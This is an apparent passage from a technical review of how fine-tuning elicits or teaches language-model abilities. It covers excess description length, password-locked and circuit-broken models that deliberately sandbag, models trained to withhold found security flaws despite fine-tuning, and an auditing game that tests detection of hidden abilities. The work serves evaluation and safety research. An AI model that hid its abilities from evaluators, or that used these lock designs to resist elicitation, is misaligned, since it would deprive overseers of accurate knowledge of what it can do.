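Lᵢ is the learner's average loss on new data after i examples. The sum runs over an unlimited supply of examples, but if the learner keeps improving, the sum stops growing once the loss reaches ε.

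They built the measure to compare ways of representing data, and one of their experiments shows why the target matters. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits from three kinds of input: raw pixels, features from a network trained on photographs, and features from a network trained to compress images of digits. With 60 examples, the compression features had the shortest prequential code. With 31,936 examples, the photograph features did, and their code was less than half as long as either of the others. To reach the target loss of 0.1, the photograph features needed 3,395 examples and the pixels needed all 31,936. The compression features never reached it. A fixed target also shows when there is too little data. At 60 examples, surplus description length gave only lower bounds for all three inputs.

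Fine-tuning experiments often have few examples and no obvious target. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract the loss that the finished model actually reaches on held-out test examples. The result is the excess description length:

EDL = P − n × L_test

This is the length of the message Alice sent, minus the length of n fresh examples encoded with the finished model. For example, two learners might each train on ten examples and finish with a test loss of 0.2 bits. The fast learner's loss falls from 2.0 to 0.2 after one example, while the gradual learner's falls evenly over all ten.

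| | Fast learner | Gradual learner |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the ten examples, bits | 2.0, then 0.2 nine times | 2.0, 1.8, 1.6 and so on down to 0.2 |
| Prequential code length | 3.8 | 11.0 |
| Cost of ten fresh examples | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| **EDL** | **1.8** | **9.0** |

If both learners saw another 990 examples and their loss stayed at 0.2, their prequential code lengths would be nearly equal, at 201.8 and 209.0 bits, but their EDLs would still be 1.8 and 9.0 bits.

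On average, EDL divided by n equals the model's mean loss on new data during training minus its final loss. The gradual learner's mean loss was 1.1 bits, 0.9 above its final loss, so with n = 10 its EDL was 9.0 bits. Both learners improved by 1.8 bits per answer. For each bit of that improvement, the fast learner absorbed 1 bit of training information and the gradual learner absorbed 5.

EDL is closely related to surplus description length. If L* is the lowest loss the learner could reach with unlimited data, and SDL is measured against L* on the same n examples, then:

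EDL = SDL − n × (L_test − L*)

With enough data, L_test approaches L* and the difference per example disappears, but the totals can still differ. If the gap between L_test and L* shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the totals stay a fixed number of bits apart.

### What EDL does in simple cases

Donoway and colleagues work through several toy models to show how EDL behaves. In the simplest, each training answer is one of four labels chosen at random, so there is nothing to learn. Sending 100 labels takes 200 bits, the trained model still needs 2 bits for each new label, and EDL is 200 − (100 × 2) = 0. They prove that EDL is never negative on average, assuming that training does not make the model worse on new data. If a model memorises random labels and becomes overconfident, it does get worse on new data, and its EDL can fall below zero.

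The test loss is essential here because a model that has memorised the 100 labels has a training loss near zero, and subtracting that would credit it with learning 200 bits. Zhang and colleagues had criticised earlier measures for counting memorised noise in this way, along with patterns that carry over to new data. Their alternative, "information transfer", compares the prequential code lengths of a set of fresh examples for two learners, one starting from the untrained model and the other from the trained model.

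One of their experiments separates an ability from a convention. They took an image model that could already read handwritten digits and trained it on new datasets. It gained a lot of information from Japanese characters and pictures of clothes, but only a little from the same digits with their labels swapped, so that every 3 might be called a 7. The "Horizontal" and "Vertical" labels that GPT-4o-mini learned for tweets were a convention of the same kind. Learning them amounts to a single bit, because there are only two ways to match the labels to the sentiments.

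The next toy model is the earlier case of eight equally likely rules for replying, where one example identifies the right rule. If the rules all give different answers to the first training question, encoding the right answer takes 3 bits. If the rule leaves no doubt about later answers, the test loss is zero and EDL is also 3 bits. The learner learns these 3 bits once and uses them on every later question.

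Donoway and colleagues also say that a label with only two possible values can carry many bits about the rule, which is true when the label is surprising. If seven of the eight rules give "yes" and the answer is "no", the label carries 3 bits and leaves only one possible rule. A "yes" is more likely but carries only about 0.2 bits, so the average over both answers is about 0.54 bits. No two-valued label can carry more than 1 bit on average. This limit rarely matters for demonstrations written in ordinary text, which have many more than two possible answers.

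A rule that applies only to rare questions adds little to EDL, even if it greatly reduces the model's loss on those questions. If a model learns something that lowers its loss by 3 bits on one test question in a hundred, its average loss falls by just 0.03 bits. An evaluator worried about a narrow dangerous skill therefore has to measure EDL on questions that need that skill rather than on a broad test.

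#### Many separate concepts

Some tasks need many pieces of knowledge that do not follow from one another, such as the vocabulary of a language. In the toy model for this, a task has K equally common concepts, and one example is enough to learn each. Knowing a concept lowers the loss on questions about it by Δ bits. EDL after n examples is then about:

K × Δ × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)]

The table applies this to 100 concepts worth 2 bits each. The last column is for a model whose loss falls by the same 2 bits after a single example, so its total EDL is 2 bits at every size.

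| Training examples | Fall in test loss, bits | EDL, bits | EDL per example | EDL per example if one example settles everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.79 | 18 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 1.26 | 53 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| 180 | 1.67 | 107 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 1.99 | 192 | 0.38 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 200 | 0.20 | 0.002 |

When the model has to learn the concepts, EDL per example rises, peaks at about 1.8 examples per concept, and then falls as more of the examples repeat concepts already covered. At the peak, the training data has included about five-sixths of the concepts. When one example provides all the information the model needs, EDL per example falls from the start.

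The top row also shows how a low EDL can mislead. After ten examples, the model that is learning concepts has an EDL of 0.9 bits, less than half that of the model that needed only one example, but its test loss has barely changed. EDL is low when a model needs little information, but also when it has learned little so far, and it is zero if the model learns nothing. EDL is therefore informative only alongside the improvement in performance, and comparisons between models are fair only if they reach about the same performance. Surplus description length with a fixed target avoids this problem because a learner that never reaches the target gets an infinite total.

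#### Format before substance

In the last toy model, the format is easy to learn and the ability is hard to learn. Suppose the format accounts for 4 bits of loss at first and the model learns it steadily over 10 examples, while the substance of the answers accounts for 2 bits and takes 1,000 examples to learn. EDL per example on the whole output is then about 2.0 bits at 10 examples, 0.3 at 100 and 1.0 at 1,000.

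A researcher who stopped at 100 examples would see EDL per example drop sharply, as it does when fine-tuning elicits an ability, even though the loss on the substance had only fallen from 2 bits to 1.8. If they scored only the answer part of the output, EDL per example would be 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0 bits, and the slow learning would be obvious. When the answer is hard to separate from its wording, Donoway and colleagues suggest teaching the model the format first, for example through clear instructions, sample answers in the prompt or separate training.

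### The proposed signatures

From these cases, Donoway and colleagues derive signs that should distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching it. EDL per example should fall steadily as the dataset grows if fine-tuning elicits the ability, but may rise before it falls if fine-tuning teaches it. Compared with the improvement, total EDL should be small for eliciting and large for teaching. They also expect the two to differ in how many bits a small set of trained weights can absorb before it becomes a bottleneck.

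A rise in EDL per example is more informative than a fall. EDL per example is the average loss so far minus the current loss, so whether it rises or falls depends only on the shape of the learning curve. Ordinary learning curves are often steep at first and then flatten gradually. Suppose a learner's excess loss after i examples is 1/√i bits. Its average over n examples is about 2/√n, and subtracting the current value leaves about 1/√n, which falls as n grows. A researcher who looked only at whether EDL per example rose or fell would classify this as eliciting, even if the model began with no knowledge of the subject.

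The total would be more informative in that case. It grows in proportion to √n, reaching about 32 bits after 1,000 examples and 100 after 10,000, whereas it would level off almost at once if training only had to select which ability the model used. Donoway and colleagues allow for this by saying only that EDL per example *may* rise in teaching. A rise can also be misleading, because many training procedures begin with a very low learning rate (the size of the adjustments to the weights), which delays early improvement.

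### Measurements on real models

*Bits That Count*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests these ideas on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Donoway and colleagues preview the experiments in their theory paper, where they list the models as Llama 3 (1 to 8 billion weights), Qwen2.5 (1.5 to 14 billion) and TinyStories-1B, which is named after a collection of very simple children's stories. The Llama and Qwen models were trained on an enormous range of text, so a model trained on such stories is a natural choice for tasks where the model must lack the ability beforehand.

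*Bits That Count* reports that eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large share of the model's best achievable performance. As predicted, EDL per token fell steadily during eliciting and rose at first during teaching, across models and tasks.

As a check, the researchers randomly permuted the labels, and EDL fell to nearly zero. This confirms that EDL does not measure memorisation or the amount of training. Like other tests with shuffled labels, the check does not show whether EDL can distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching it.

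The best evidence for that comes from an experiment that changed what a model knew. The researchers chose a task that showed the signature of teaching and taught the model the underlying skill in advance, in their example multiplication using operator notation. The task then showed the signature of eliciting, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of about 10 to 100.

Pre-teaching avoids the problems of comparing large models with small ones, since the two versions have the same architecture, size and original pre-training, and the researchers know which one was taught the skill. The experiment shows that prior knowledge of a skill can cause the change in EDL. It is less clear how far this carries over to natural cases. Multiplication is a narrow skill with a definite rule, and the model had just practised it. An ability picked up from scattered text during pre-training might be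 weaker or less complete, so eliciting it could take more information. It is also hard to know independently what a Llama model could already do on tasks such as reading comprehension, so it is difficult to check whether the signature gives the right answer.

### Bits per trained weight

The remaining signature is the point at which LoRA starts to do worse than full fine-tuning. It is measured in information absorbed per weight, which is EDL divided by the number of trained weights. Donoway and colleagues report that LoRA starts to do worse above about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per weight when fine-tuning elicits an ability, but only above 1 bit per weight when it teaches one. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* suggests a similar way to tell the two apart, but counts trained weights instead of bits.

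Eliciting has the lower threshold, so it needs more trained weights than teaching for the same number of bits. If a task required 1,000 bits, LoRA would need 10,000 to 100,000 trained weights to keep up at the eliciting rates, but fewer than 1,000 at the teaching rate. In practice, teaching usually still needs more weights in total because it requires many more bits.

Both thresholds can be compared with estimates of how much models can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimate that language models hold at most 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Many Bits Can an Adapter Write?*, find that LoRA stores a couple of bits per trained weight. Both studies measured memorised material, which EDL leaves out, so the comparison is rough. Still, the teaching threshold is of the same order as these limits, which suggests that LoRA falls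 behind in teaching because it runs out of storage. The eliciting threshold is at least ten times lower, so a lack of storage is unlikely to explain it. Donoway and colleagues have no theory that predicts either threshold.

Researchers can also measure the information in a LoRA directly, by compressing it after training. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (David, Caillon and Allauzen, 2026) looks for the smallest compressed file that still gives the base model 90 percent of the improvement from fine-tuning, and reports its size in bits per number in the original LoRA. The result depended on the base model as well as the data. Of three datasets, one for tagging financial reports needed the fewest bits on six of the seven base models, but a mathematics dataset needed fewer on Qwen2.5-7B.

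The size of a compressed update is a poor guide to whether the model already had the ability. For mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B needed 0.41 bits per number, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version already specialised in mathematics, needed 1.03, even though a model with more of the ability might be expected to need a smaller update. One possible reason is that each compressed file has to preserve 90 percent of that model's own improvement, and a specialised model may have had only small, intricate improvements left to make. The figures also depend on the compression method, and David and colleagues stress that they are not theoretical minimums. Even 0.41 bits per number comes to more than 16 million bits, because a LoRA of the size they used contains about 40 million numbers on Qwen2.5-7B.

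### Limits of the measure

EDL depends on the training procedure as well as the model and the data. Lowering the learning rate could make the fast learner's curve look like the gradual learner's, which would raise its EDL from 1.8 bits towards 9.0 without changing what it knew before training. Donoway and colleagues argue that EDL should depend on the procedure, because some procedures extract information from data more efficiently than others. They advise holding the procedure fixed in comparisons.

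That advice does not fully solve the problem, because a learning rate that suits one model may be too low for another. Whitney and colleagues, whose measure has the same weakness, suggest combining several learning algorithms. An evaluator could also try a range of settings and use the lowest EDL among those that reach the same final performance. In the story, Alice would pick the best of, say, eight agreed procedures and send Bob 3 bits to tell him which one to use.

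Small values of EDL are also hard to measure. The formula multiplies the test loss by the number of training examples, so with 1,000 examples, an error of 0.01 bits in the test loss changes EDL by 10 bits. That is more than either learner's entire EDL in the ten-example case. With only a few examples, the error is multiplied less, but EDL then depends heavily on which examples come first. Donoway and colleagues recommend reporting how much EDL varies across datasets or random orderings.

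A large EDL does not necessarily mean that the model learned much of substance. Suppose a model can do a task but so strongly favors another way of answering that it gives the right answer a probability of one in a million. The first example then takes about 20 bits to encode, even if it shows the model only which way to answer. Scoring only the answer does not help if the model's usual way of answering changes the answer itself.

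EDL also doesn't show how a model improved. Donoway and colleagues point out that two models can have similar EDLs but very different internal representations, and that better predictions may come from a real grasp of the task, memorised patterns or a statistical shortcut in the data. If a shortcut is simple, a model with no relevant ability could learn it from a few bits and then do well on test questions that contain the same shortcut, so its improvement would look like elicitation.

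Finally, the framework covers only supervised fine-tuning, in which every example comes with an answer to encode. In reinforcement learning, Alice has no list of correct answers to send. She could send the rewards instead, but the attempts being rewarded would change as the model changed, and it is unclear what should replace the n fresh examples. Donoway and colleagues leave this case to future work, so we cannot yet use EDL to tell whether the reasoning gains from reinforcement learning were elicited or taught.

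## Tests on models whose abilities were hidden on purpose

Researchers seldom know for certain what an ordinary model could do before they fine-tuned it, so it is hard to check whether fast learning points to a latent ability. One way around this is to hide an ability deliberately. Researchers take a model that can do a task, train it to do the task badly unless the prompt contains a password, and then measure how much fine-tuning it takes to restore good performance without the password. They know the ability is there, so if the model learns slowly, judging by learning speed gives the wrong answer.

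The idea comes from an online post, *Password-locked models*, which argued that after supervised fine-tuning on good demonstrations, such a model could not look much weaker than it really was. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues tested this claim on a range of tasks.

### How a password lock works

Greenblatt and colleagues trained each model to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. When the same kinds of problem came with the password, the model learned to give a strong model's answers or, on multiple-choice questions, the correct ones. The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed at both ends of the prompt. Four-fifths of the prompts with weak answers contained some other sentence, such as "Fluffy rugs are the best", so the model had to learn to respond only to the password.

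| Task | Model with the hidden ability | Model it imitates without the password | Source of good demonstrations | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 | 3,837 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 | 12,500 |
| Explaining what is wrong with a piece of code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's reference explanations | 3,726 |
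| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Answer key | 15,439 |

The weak models first received some training on each task, because without it they often made no real attempt. The locked models therefore learned to give poor answers in roughly the right form. This removes a common problem with learning curves, because fine-tuning could not raise the locked models' scores much just by teaching them the answer format.

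Greenblatt and colleagues used separate problems for locking, fine-tuning and testing. They treated each model's score with the password as the ceiling, then measured how close the fine-tuned model came to it without the password.

### One demonstration is often enough

On the three tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than 4. One worked solution cannot contain the methods for 2,500 other mathematics problems, so the model must have had them already. This makes a control model almost unnecessary here for establishing the premise missing from the rule of thumb.

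However, Greenblatt and colleagues made between 256 and 1,024 passes over the single demonstration, and chose whichever of three settings gave the best test scores. So the result shows that the models needed very little data, but not that they changed after very little training. An evaluator who trains on each example only once might see a much slower recovery.

The researchers also fine-tuned on problems from one field and tested on others. Training on one branch of mathematics restored performance on the other branches as much as training on all of them did. When a model was locked on both coding and mathematics, demonstrations from one raised its scores on both. Improvements usually spread between fields even when each had its own password, though on MMLU the results varied by subject. Examples from one field can teach little about an unrelated one, so an improvement that spreads this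 widely is good evidence that fine-tuning elicited the ability, however many examples were used.

### Why multiple-choice questions took hundreds of examples

MMLU was an exception in that recovering most of the performance took a few hundred examples, even though Mistral-7B had the knowledge all along. Someone judging by the number of examples might well have concluded that the fine-tuning had taught the model something.

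Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that each example in the other tasks was more informative and harder to memorise because it contained a whole written answer. In a post about the study, Roger and Greenblatt write that a classification task provides only a few bits per demonstration. With four options, the right letter conveys about 2 bits to a model that is guessing, so 300 questions provide about 600 bits. If each token of a 200-token program conveys 1 bit, the program provides 200 bits. In this example, the 300 questions provide only about three times as many bits as one program.

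Low information probably isn't the whole explanation. Suppose that the locked model only has to choose between two ways of answering. The weak way is to guess among four options. The strong way puts 60 percent on one option, divides the rest equally among the other three, and is right 60 percent of the time. The average evidence from one labelled question in favour of the strong way is then:

0.6 × log₂(0.60 ÷ 0.25) + 0.4 × log₂(0.133 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 0.4 bits

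An ideal learner that started with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the strong way would need 10 bits of evidence, or about 25 questions, to bring the odds to even. That is many more than one question but far fewer than a few hundred.

Real training can fall short of this ideal in at least two ways. A model can fit a few dozen questions by memorising the letter that goes with each, without changing how it answers others. Long solutions are harder to memorise. The learning rate may also have mattered, since Greenblatt and colleagues set it ten times lower for MMLU than for the other tasks. They do not offer this as an explanation, and measuring how much of the delay it caused would require a run with matched settings.

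### When the demonstrations are poor

Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned the locked models on answers from Llama-7B, a model of middling ability. The locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below their own full ability, and adding demonstrations did not fix this. A learning curve can therefore level off because of the quality of the demonstrations rather than because the model has reached its limit. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of some real safety tests, including one in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model to test for dangerous abilities.

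Correct demonstrations can also be hard for a model to imitate. On the task of explaining mistakes in code, the locked model learned quickly from the reference explanations but never reached its ceiling. It reached that ceiling when trained on demonstrations from the strong model whose answers it had learned to give with the password. Reinforcement learning had made this strong model better at the task than imitating the reference explanations could.

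Greenblatt and colleagues used reinforcement learning without demonstrations, rewarding correct answers. This often recovered most of the performance if the model's weak answers were sometimes right. Recovery was much worse on mathematics when the model was locked to imitate Pythia-1B, which is so bad at mathematics that the locked model rarely produced a good solution to reward. A model locked to produce random tokens gave no correct answers to reward.

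As a sanity check, Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned the locked models on the weak model's own answers. This slightly raised the scores on two of the four tasks, although it should not have helped. The locked models already imitated these answers, so they could learn little from them about solving the problems, and the training must have disturbed the lock instead. The effect was much smaller than that of good demonstrations and was greatest with four times as many passes over the data, so it explains only a small part of the main results.

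How quickly a hidden ability surfaces depends partly on how it was hidden. In their first attempt at locking MMLU, Greenblatt and colleagues trained the model to copy Mistral-7B's probabilities for each option when it saw the password. Training on weak answers undid this lock much more easily than the one that replaced it, which used the answer key instead of the probabilities.

### Locking a model from the start

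Fine-tuning created these locks, and earlier work, including that of Jain and colleagues, suggests that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that more fine-tuning easily undoes. The locks might therefore have been unusually easy to remove. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues built a toy task with models of 18 million weights, small enough to train from scratch.

Each problem gives the model four digits and a list of functions, drawn from a set of 32, to apply to them in order. The model must apply every function correctly when it has the password, but 16 of the 32 do nothing when it doesn't. Some models learned all 32 functions properly before fine-tuning added the password lock. Others trained on the locked data from the beginning, so they never answered well without the password.

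The models locked from scratch needed 2 to 4 times as much data to recover to the same extent. Among the models locked by fine-tuning, those locked with more data were harder to unlock. Even the models locked from scratch needed few demonstrations. But all of these models already had the ability, and the amount of data needed to recover it still varied by a factor of 2 to 4, which is a reason not to treat any particular number of examples as the boundary between eliciting and teaching.

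### Harder locks

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues used circuit-breaking to make password locks more resistant to elicitation. This method trains a model so that certain prompts, here those without the password, disrupt its internal activity. Prompting could still bring out the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning could on a coding task. The researchers recommend fine-tuning whenever evaluators can do it.

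Later results with small training sets were less favourable to fine-tuning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning with prompting on Mistral models that had the two kinds of lock from *The Elicitation Game*. The scores below are percentages of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, and the fine-tuning scores are averages over five runs. Guessing would score about 25 percent. "Instruct" refers to a version trained to follow instructions.

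| Method | Password-locked base | Password-locked instruct | Circuit-broken base | Circuit-broken instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Fine-tuning every weight | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |

The password-locked instruct model scored 51 percent with five examples in its prompt, but only 18 percent after a red team fine-tuned all its weights.

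 An evaluator who relied on that fine-tuning alone would have concluded that the ability was absent.

The results of fine-tuning also varied greatly from run to run. In another experiment, Niyigaba and colleagues told ordinary models to answer badly, without changing their weights. Under this instruction, Qwen3-32B correctly answered about 18 percent of a set of school science questions. Fine-tuning all its weights on a few correct demonstrations raised this to 77 percent on average, with a spread of 32 points between runs. A single slow or failed run is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, even when the average over many runs is good.

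Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) found fine-tuning far more reliable on plain password locks in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. They locked eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, also on multiple-choice science questions, and fine-tuning recovered 90 to 103 percent of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores. The models, questions and training settings differed from those of Niyigaba and colleagues, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most.

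When Le and colleagues added circuit-breaking, fine-tuning recovered at most 19 percent of the gap. The ability was still there, since accuracy with the password stayed within 4 percentage points of the original ceiling, and removing the weights that circuit-breaking had added brought back the ordinary lock. Yet fine-tuning worked well on the circuit-broken base model in the table above, so circuit-broken locks evidently differ greatly in strength.

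Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, built models to resist fine-tuning. The models look for security flaws in code and report the easy ones but withhold those a weaker reviewer would miss. The researchers repeatedly simulated an evaluator's fine-tuning and adjusted the model so that it would still withhold those flaws afterwards. The model still named the withheld flaws in its private reasoning, which is direct evidence that it had kept the ability to find them.

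Light fine-tuning that unlocked ordinary password-locked models did not unlock these models, and this included one kind of training that the researchers had not used to build them. Heavier training did unlock them. Finke and colleagues also gave the same fine-tuning to the original model, whose abilities were not hidden, and it got worse at finding the harder flaws. So when a model still performs badly after fine-tuning, the training may have damaged the ability it was meant to reveal. An evaluator can check for this by giving the same training to a comparable model that is known to perform well.

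### Only half of the comparison

Experiments with locked models help estimate how often fast learning occurs when an ability is latent, but they cannot show how often it occurs when the ability is absent, because every locked model has the ability.

The missing half of the test would need models that never had the ability. In the toy task, for example, researchers could train a model in which 16 of the functions always do nothing, with or without the password, and then count the examples it needs to learn them. For the larger tasks, they could fine-tune Pythia-1B on the same demonstrations as the locked model. This would be a rough control, since Pythia-1B is smaller than the locked model and was pre-trained differently, but it would show how much of the improvement a weak model could get from the data.

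Locked models are more useful for interpreting slow learning. In the earlier invented example, slow learning divided the odds that the ability was latent by 7, on the assumption that 10 percent of latent abilities surface slowly. At 25 percent, it would divide them by only 2.8. The MMLU and circuit-breaking results and the variation between runs are reasons to choose a higher figure than 10 percent, at least when the training set is small or someone may have hidden the ability well.

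Although three of the four tasks were learned fast, these experiments can't be used to estimate the chance of fast learning, because Greenblatt and colleagues did not draw the tasks at random from the abilities that evaluators care about. A remark in the discussion of the LessWrong post *three types of model organism* makes the related point that deliberately built test models can show that a kind of failure exists, but can never prove that it doesn't. The post counts password-locked models among those meant to be as difficult as possible, and another remark in the discussion explains that the hope is to have good reason to believe such models are strictly harder than the real case. One ability that surfaces slowly is enough to refute the claim that latent abilities always surface fast. But any number of quick recoveries is reassuring about an ability hidden in a different way only if there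 is reason to think that the locks were at least as hard to open.

### Are planted abilities easier to surface than natural ones?

Greenblatt and colleagues note that their locked models practised the good behaviour directly, with the password in the prompt, so it may be unusually prominent inside them. A model that has picked up an ability from scattered text, and has never been asked to use it in that form, may need more examples. The lock is also simple, since the model only has to check for a password, whereas what keeps a natural ability hidden may depend on context in complicated ways.

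Le and colleagues found something like a switch inside the locked models. They measured the model's internal activity along the direction that best separated its answers with the password from those without it, then changed the value along that direction. Accuracy stayed at the locked level until the value passed a threshold, then jumped. If fine-tuning only has to push a few such values past a threshold, that would explain why a handful of examples can be enough. An ability that nobody deliberately locked may have no comparable switch.

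Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* raises the same worry, that planted behaviours may be "shallow" in a way that real ones are not. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals they developed in training.

Some results make the gap look smaller. Greenblatt and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems well in English and badly in Spanish, where formulas used a different notation. The model saw no correct solutions in the Spanish format during locking, but it produced them after a few demonstrations. So an ability can appear quickly in a format the model never practised, although it had practised the underlying mathematics.

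Le and colleagues also hid an ability in what they call an arguably more natural way. They used reinforcement learning to reward a model for wrong answers when the prompt suggested that it was being tested, and varied the wording so that no fixed phrase could act as a password. The model developed a similar internal switch, and they restored nearly all its performance by editing its internal activity, without fine-tuning. But when they trained models the same way to write free text instead of choosing an answer, in three of four runs no edit restored performance while keeping the text fluent. Because these experiments tested edits rather than fine-tuning, they give little evidence about how many demonstrations such a model would need.

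Natural abilities could also be easier to surface in some cases. A locked model has been trained on thousands of bad answers, while an ordinary model may fail only because nobody has made clear what is wanted. Roger and Greenblatt think that training an ordinary model on good demonstrations in a few areas may improve its answers across a very wide range of areas. They add that more capable models generally learn from fewer examples, so future models that hide abilities on purpose might take fewer examples to unlock than the 7-billion-weight models in their study.

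They expected that, for models built like today's, 100 ideal demonstrations would probably close 95 percent of the gap on any task as narrow as the MATH problems, even if the model was trying to hide its ability. By "ideal" they meant close to how the model would do the task at its best. Evaluators may have no such demonstrations for an ability that exceeds what people can do.

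## Using learning speed to find out which models hide something

Every model in the password-lock experiments had a hidden ability, so each quick recovery was evidence that fine-tuning can elicit one. An evaluator with an unfamiliar model does not know whether a low score means that the model is sandbagging or that it is bad at the task. Fine-tuning can catch sandbagging without raising false alarms only if the same training improves sandbagging models noticeably more than models that are not sandbagging.

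### A game with two teams

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, published in December 2025. A team of builders prepared five models, and a team of investigators had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tasks.

The builders password-locked two of the models, Cedar and Oak. They gave some models odd habits to confuse the investigators, and chose tasks on which harmless models might look suspicious. A harmless model could score at most 5 percentage points below the model they made it from. The investigators also had a reference model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was weaker than most of the others but known to be harmless.

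In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and looked for internal activity associated with dishonesty. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune on up to 16 demonstrations from a stronger model. To win, they had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90 percent to each sandbagging model and at most 50 percent to each harmless model.

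| Model | What it was | Probability without training, % | Probability with training, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Harmless, but overuses double negatives | 92 | 92 |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switches to Greek, Chinese or Arabic | 91 | 49 |
| Yew | Harmless; the reference model plus 300 layers that do nothing | 95 | 95 |
| Cedar | Sandbags on most tasks by imitating the reference model | 25 | 96 |
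| Oak | Sandbags only on hacking puzzles, and overuses double negatives | 93 | 49 |

Without training, the investigators classified only Oak correctly, and they were more suspicious of its reasoning than of its hacking, although it was sandbagging on hacking and not on reasoning. They concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. With training, they classified Cedar and Maple correctly but changed to the wrong answer on Oak, leaving two correct out of five. The investigators' stated probabilities may be more extreme than their real beliefs, since the rules rewarded confidence.

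Fine-tuning could have done better than this score suggests. The investigators ran out of time before they could train any model on a hacking or tic-tac-toe demonstration, and they never trained Yew at all. They did check whether training Oak on other tasks improved its hacking. It did not, so they became less suspicious of Oak, which was sandbagging. The researchers did the missing runs after the game, when they knew the answers.

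### What one demonstration did

The investigators used only one demonstration per task, because they expected a single example to help harmless models less. They looked for a question that Claude Opus 4 reliably got right and the model under test reliably got wrong, then trained the model on Claude's solution for up to 64 passes. They tested the model at six points, including once before training, and kept the best result. Random variation could therefore produce an apparent gain but not an apparent loss.

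The table shows the gains in percentage points, including those from the runs after the game. Bold marks the tasks on which the model was sandbagging by more than 5 points. The last column is for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, from which the builders made both Cedar and Oak. A dash means the results include no run for that combination.

| Task | Baobab | Maple | Yew | Reference | Cedar | Oak | Original of Cedar and Oak |
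|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 | **17** | 7 | 2 |
| Writing code (BigCodeBench) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Hacking puzzles (Intercode CTF) | – | – | 7 | 4 | **28** | **36** | 6 |
| Hard science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 10 | 5 | 9 | 6 | **17** | 5 | 5 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 70 | 54 | – | 3 | **41** | – | 0 |

A single demonstration restored the hidden performance in every bold cell. Cedar's score on the hacking puzzles, for example, rose from 31 to 59 percent, compared with the 58 percent it scored when its prompt contained the password.

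But no single threshold separates the bold cells from the rest. Catching Cedar on reasoning or science would require a threshold of 17 points or lower, which would also flag Baobab and Maple on tic-tac-toe. The threshold would have to be above 70 points to clear Baobab, and then it would catch nothing. A separate threshold for tic-tac-toe wouldn't help either, because Cedar gained less on it than the two harmless models did.

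Baobab and Maple improved so much because the opponent in the tic-tac-toe test always plays the same way, so a model can avoid losing by copying the moves from a single demonstration. The original models that the builders turned into Baobab and Maple scored only 18 and 4 percent, so the builders had not planted the poor play. The reference model already scored 97 percent, so it could not show that harmless models can improve this much.

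Without tic-tac-toe, the groups do separate. The smallest gain from sandbagging is 17 points and the largest harmless gain is 10, so a threshold of 15 would have classified every other cell correctly. But a good threshold is easy to choose after seeing the answers, and this one is based on four cases of sandbagging in two models. The gap between 10 and 17 is also small compared with the variation between runs. Yew computes exactly what the reference model does, yet it gained nothing on code while the reference model gained 8 points. The researchers used different learning rates for the two, which may explain some of the difference.

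Adjusting for how much room each model had to improve doesn't help either. Cedar got 63 percent of the science questions wrong before training, so its gain of 17 points removed about 27 percent of its errors. The reference model was hiding nothing, yet its gain of 10 points on reasoning removed about 26 percent of its errors.

The gain from the demonstration is also a poor measure of how much a model was hiding. The password raised Oak's hacking score by 13 points, but the demonstration raised it by 36. On the science questions, the password raised Cedar's score by 8 points and the demonstration raised it by 17, so about half of Cedar's gain was improvement beyond what the password unlocked. A model that hid 8 points and gained only those 8 would look less suspicious than Baobab, which hid nothing and gained 10.

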